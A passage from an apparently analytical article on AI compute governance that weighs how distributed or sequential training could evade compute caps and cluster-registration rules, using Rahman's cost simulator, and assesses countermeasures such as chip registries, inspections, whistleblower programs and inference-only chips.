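Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes the opposite view, without naming Ball. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers with enough computing power to train a frontier model, even if training is split across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information to catch customers who use several of them. The article adds that secret sites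 would be too big to hide, or would need conspicuous fiber-optic cables between them. It makes an exception for reinforcement learning, which needs less communication and might remove the need for large sites and new cables.

Rahman has since used a simulator to estimate this. In his scenarios, the evader has about two years, ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and at most 16 H100-equivalents per site. The simulator starts with the number of operations the chips perform, then deducts the losses from exchanging updates infrequently, from compressing them and from copies of the model drifting apart. Drift usually causes the largest loss. The simulator deducts more if the sites have too little memory for a model of the best size, because the developer must then train a smaller model for longer than is efficient.

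In the 10^25 scenario, for example, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Distributing the work reduces this to the equivalent of 10^25 in one data center, and using the small model reduces it further to 6.4 × 10^24.

| Target, after distribution losses (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent after both deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
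| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The study concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold. The operation counts do exceed them all, but the larger runs look like poor value in the last column. Raising the cost from $441 million to $3.8 billion, a nearly ninefold increase, improves the model by less than a doubling of computation would. Rahman considers the second deduction too harsh for moderate cases, since developers often deliberately train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. The model in the last row isn't a moderate case, because it was trained with 51 times the ideal amount of data.

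These estimates extrapolate a long way. The simulator's main settings come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but the scenarios use up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B was a partial check, and it did better on compression than the simulator had assumed. But the simulator also assumes the evader has unlimited fresh training data, which would be hard to find for the largest runs.

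The answer depends on how high the threshold is. Near the frontier, Heim and Pilz's point about money and ownership holds up well, but the claim about cables doesn't, because the simulated sites use ordinary broadband. At 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft sets its cap, Ball is much closer to right, because thousands of companies could set up two sites and spend $1.6 million.

Neither side says much about a company that does its training runs one after another in its own large data center. Chip purchase records won't show that this week's permitted run continued last week's.

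### The sixteen-chip rule

To counter scattered hardware, the MIRI draft requires registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and bans breaking them up. Purchase records should make the ban fairly easy to enforce against anyone who already had a large cluster, but the ban does less against someone who bought chips in small lots from the beginning.

For those cases, the draft relies on its definition of a cluster. The definition, which MIRI quotes in full, groups chips together if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". The sites in Rahman's scenarios are far apart, and their connections are 250 times slower than the limit, so only the last condition covers them. To use it, an inspector has to show what the chips were doing. As MIRI acknowledges, the draft had already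 forbidden distributed training, but the owner of a small site could deny taking part.

The original rule also had a gap concerning memory. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips calculate slightly more slowly than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory compared with 1,280. A site with more memory can hold a larger model, which removes much of the penalty for distributing the work. MIRI has therefore proposed also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which would make evasion more expensive but not stop it. Rahman estimates that an evader would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost roughly 50 percent more. In an earlier post, MIRI wrote that the change "nearly doubles" the cost for frontier-scale models.

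The amendment would not help enforce the MIRI draft's own cap, though. In the simulator, the cheapest way to reach 10^24 FLOP is to use two sites with 16 H100s each. Each site has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so both would remain unregistered.

### Inspectors and informants

Rahman also rated possible countermeasures. The ratings are his judgments and don't come from the simulator.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
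|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends only the first four. Capping everyone's bandwidth would be politically hopeless, and traffic monitoring is too easy to defeat.

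A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Because training runs that use the newest methods can continue after losing a site, inspectors would do better to visit all the suspected sites at the same time than one by one.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to put American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and computing records. These records would be the most useful evidence available for detecting structuring, because the code and logs would normally show which weights a run started from, and the messages might show why the company stopped the run when it did. The proposal's supporters think inspections could also verify limits on post-training, which would help with chained fine-tunes. But inspections would expose each company's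 methods to a rival country, and they would miss any unregistered company that nobody knows to inspect.

Whistleblowers could expose unauthorized training without any new technology. The US securities fraud program pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill that would create a similar program for illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests extending the idea to unauthorized training. He argues that distributed training is especially exposed to informants, since hundreds of sites need people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. MIRI's post went further, describing "tens of thousands of nodes", but in the later study the largest run needs 4,706 sites and a run of 10^24 needs only two, which a handful of loyal employees could maintain.

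Sequential runs in one data center need even fewer people, and those people may not realize that anything is wrong, because resuming a checkpoint is routine work. An engineer can report a violation only if the rules state plainly that the runs count together, so a clear lineage rule would help with detection as well as counting.

A regulator can also start from the finished model. Erben and colleagues suggest using scaling laws in reverse to estimate from a model's test scores how much computation its training probably took. If a developer declares 9 × 10^21 FLOP but the model performs like others trained with 10^23, the declared computation doesn't explain its performance. The explanation might be ten earlier runs, distillation from a teacher model, better data or a better algorithm. Test scores can't distinguish between these, but they give the regulator a reason to ask for the training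 records. Unlike the cloud method, this check works wherever the training took place and however many customers were billed for it.

### Chips that can't train

The remaining approach is to control the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that new chips are a promising place to start because they depend on so few companies. TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging they need, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A coalition could therefore count every new chip or, in the worst case, halt production. According to *The Closing Window*, tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already distributed.

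New chips could also report where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay before the answer limits how far away the chip can be. If a group of chips stopped answering, that would itself be a warning. Manufacturers can't add this feature to many of the chips already in use, and an evader could combine those older chips with newer ones.

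In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed going further and making chips that can run AI models but can't practically train them. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of them, described the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips suited to frontier training. The new "inference-only" chips would restrict operations needed for training but not for running a finished model. Some could even have one approved model's weights built into their circuits. Owners would gradually retire their old chips, and the pause could last ten years.

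If the plan worked, most of the problems of counting would disappear for new hardware, because splitting a run, chaining fine-tunes or setting up affiliates is no use to a developer if none of its chips can do the training. The plan should also limit the economic cost, since people could keep using existing models. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen suggest in Mint that researchers could keep some training chips in "scientific preserves" under international control, for declared projects. Those preserves would need their own classes and limits, so structuring could return there on a smaller scale.

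The old chips are the bigger difficulty. The plan needs a census of them and a way to verify that they aren't used for training before their owners retire them, and Fithian says the verification tools are still under development. He is fairly relaxed about this because he has a very large violation in mind. He thinks GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be hard to disguise. The op-ed in Mint concedes that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect.

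That reasoning suits a pause meant to stop anyone from going well beyond Astra, but it is much less reassuring for one with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and the census finds 99 percent of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough for more than 3,000 pairs of sites like those in Rahman's cheapest scenario. Small violations also become more dangerous as algorithms improve, and the authors make the length of their pause depend partly on how fast that happens.

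Reinforcement learning is a problem even for the new inference-only chips, because they are good at generating the attempts a model learns from. If they could load any weights, a project like INTELLECT-2 would need old training chips for only about a fifth of the work. Holliday mentions the option of restricting the new chips to approved models, which would prevent most of this because each updated version of the model would be unapproved. An approved model could still generate training data for a student model, but training the student would require training chips.
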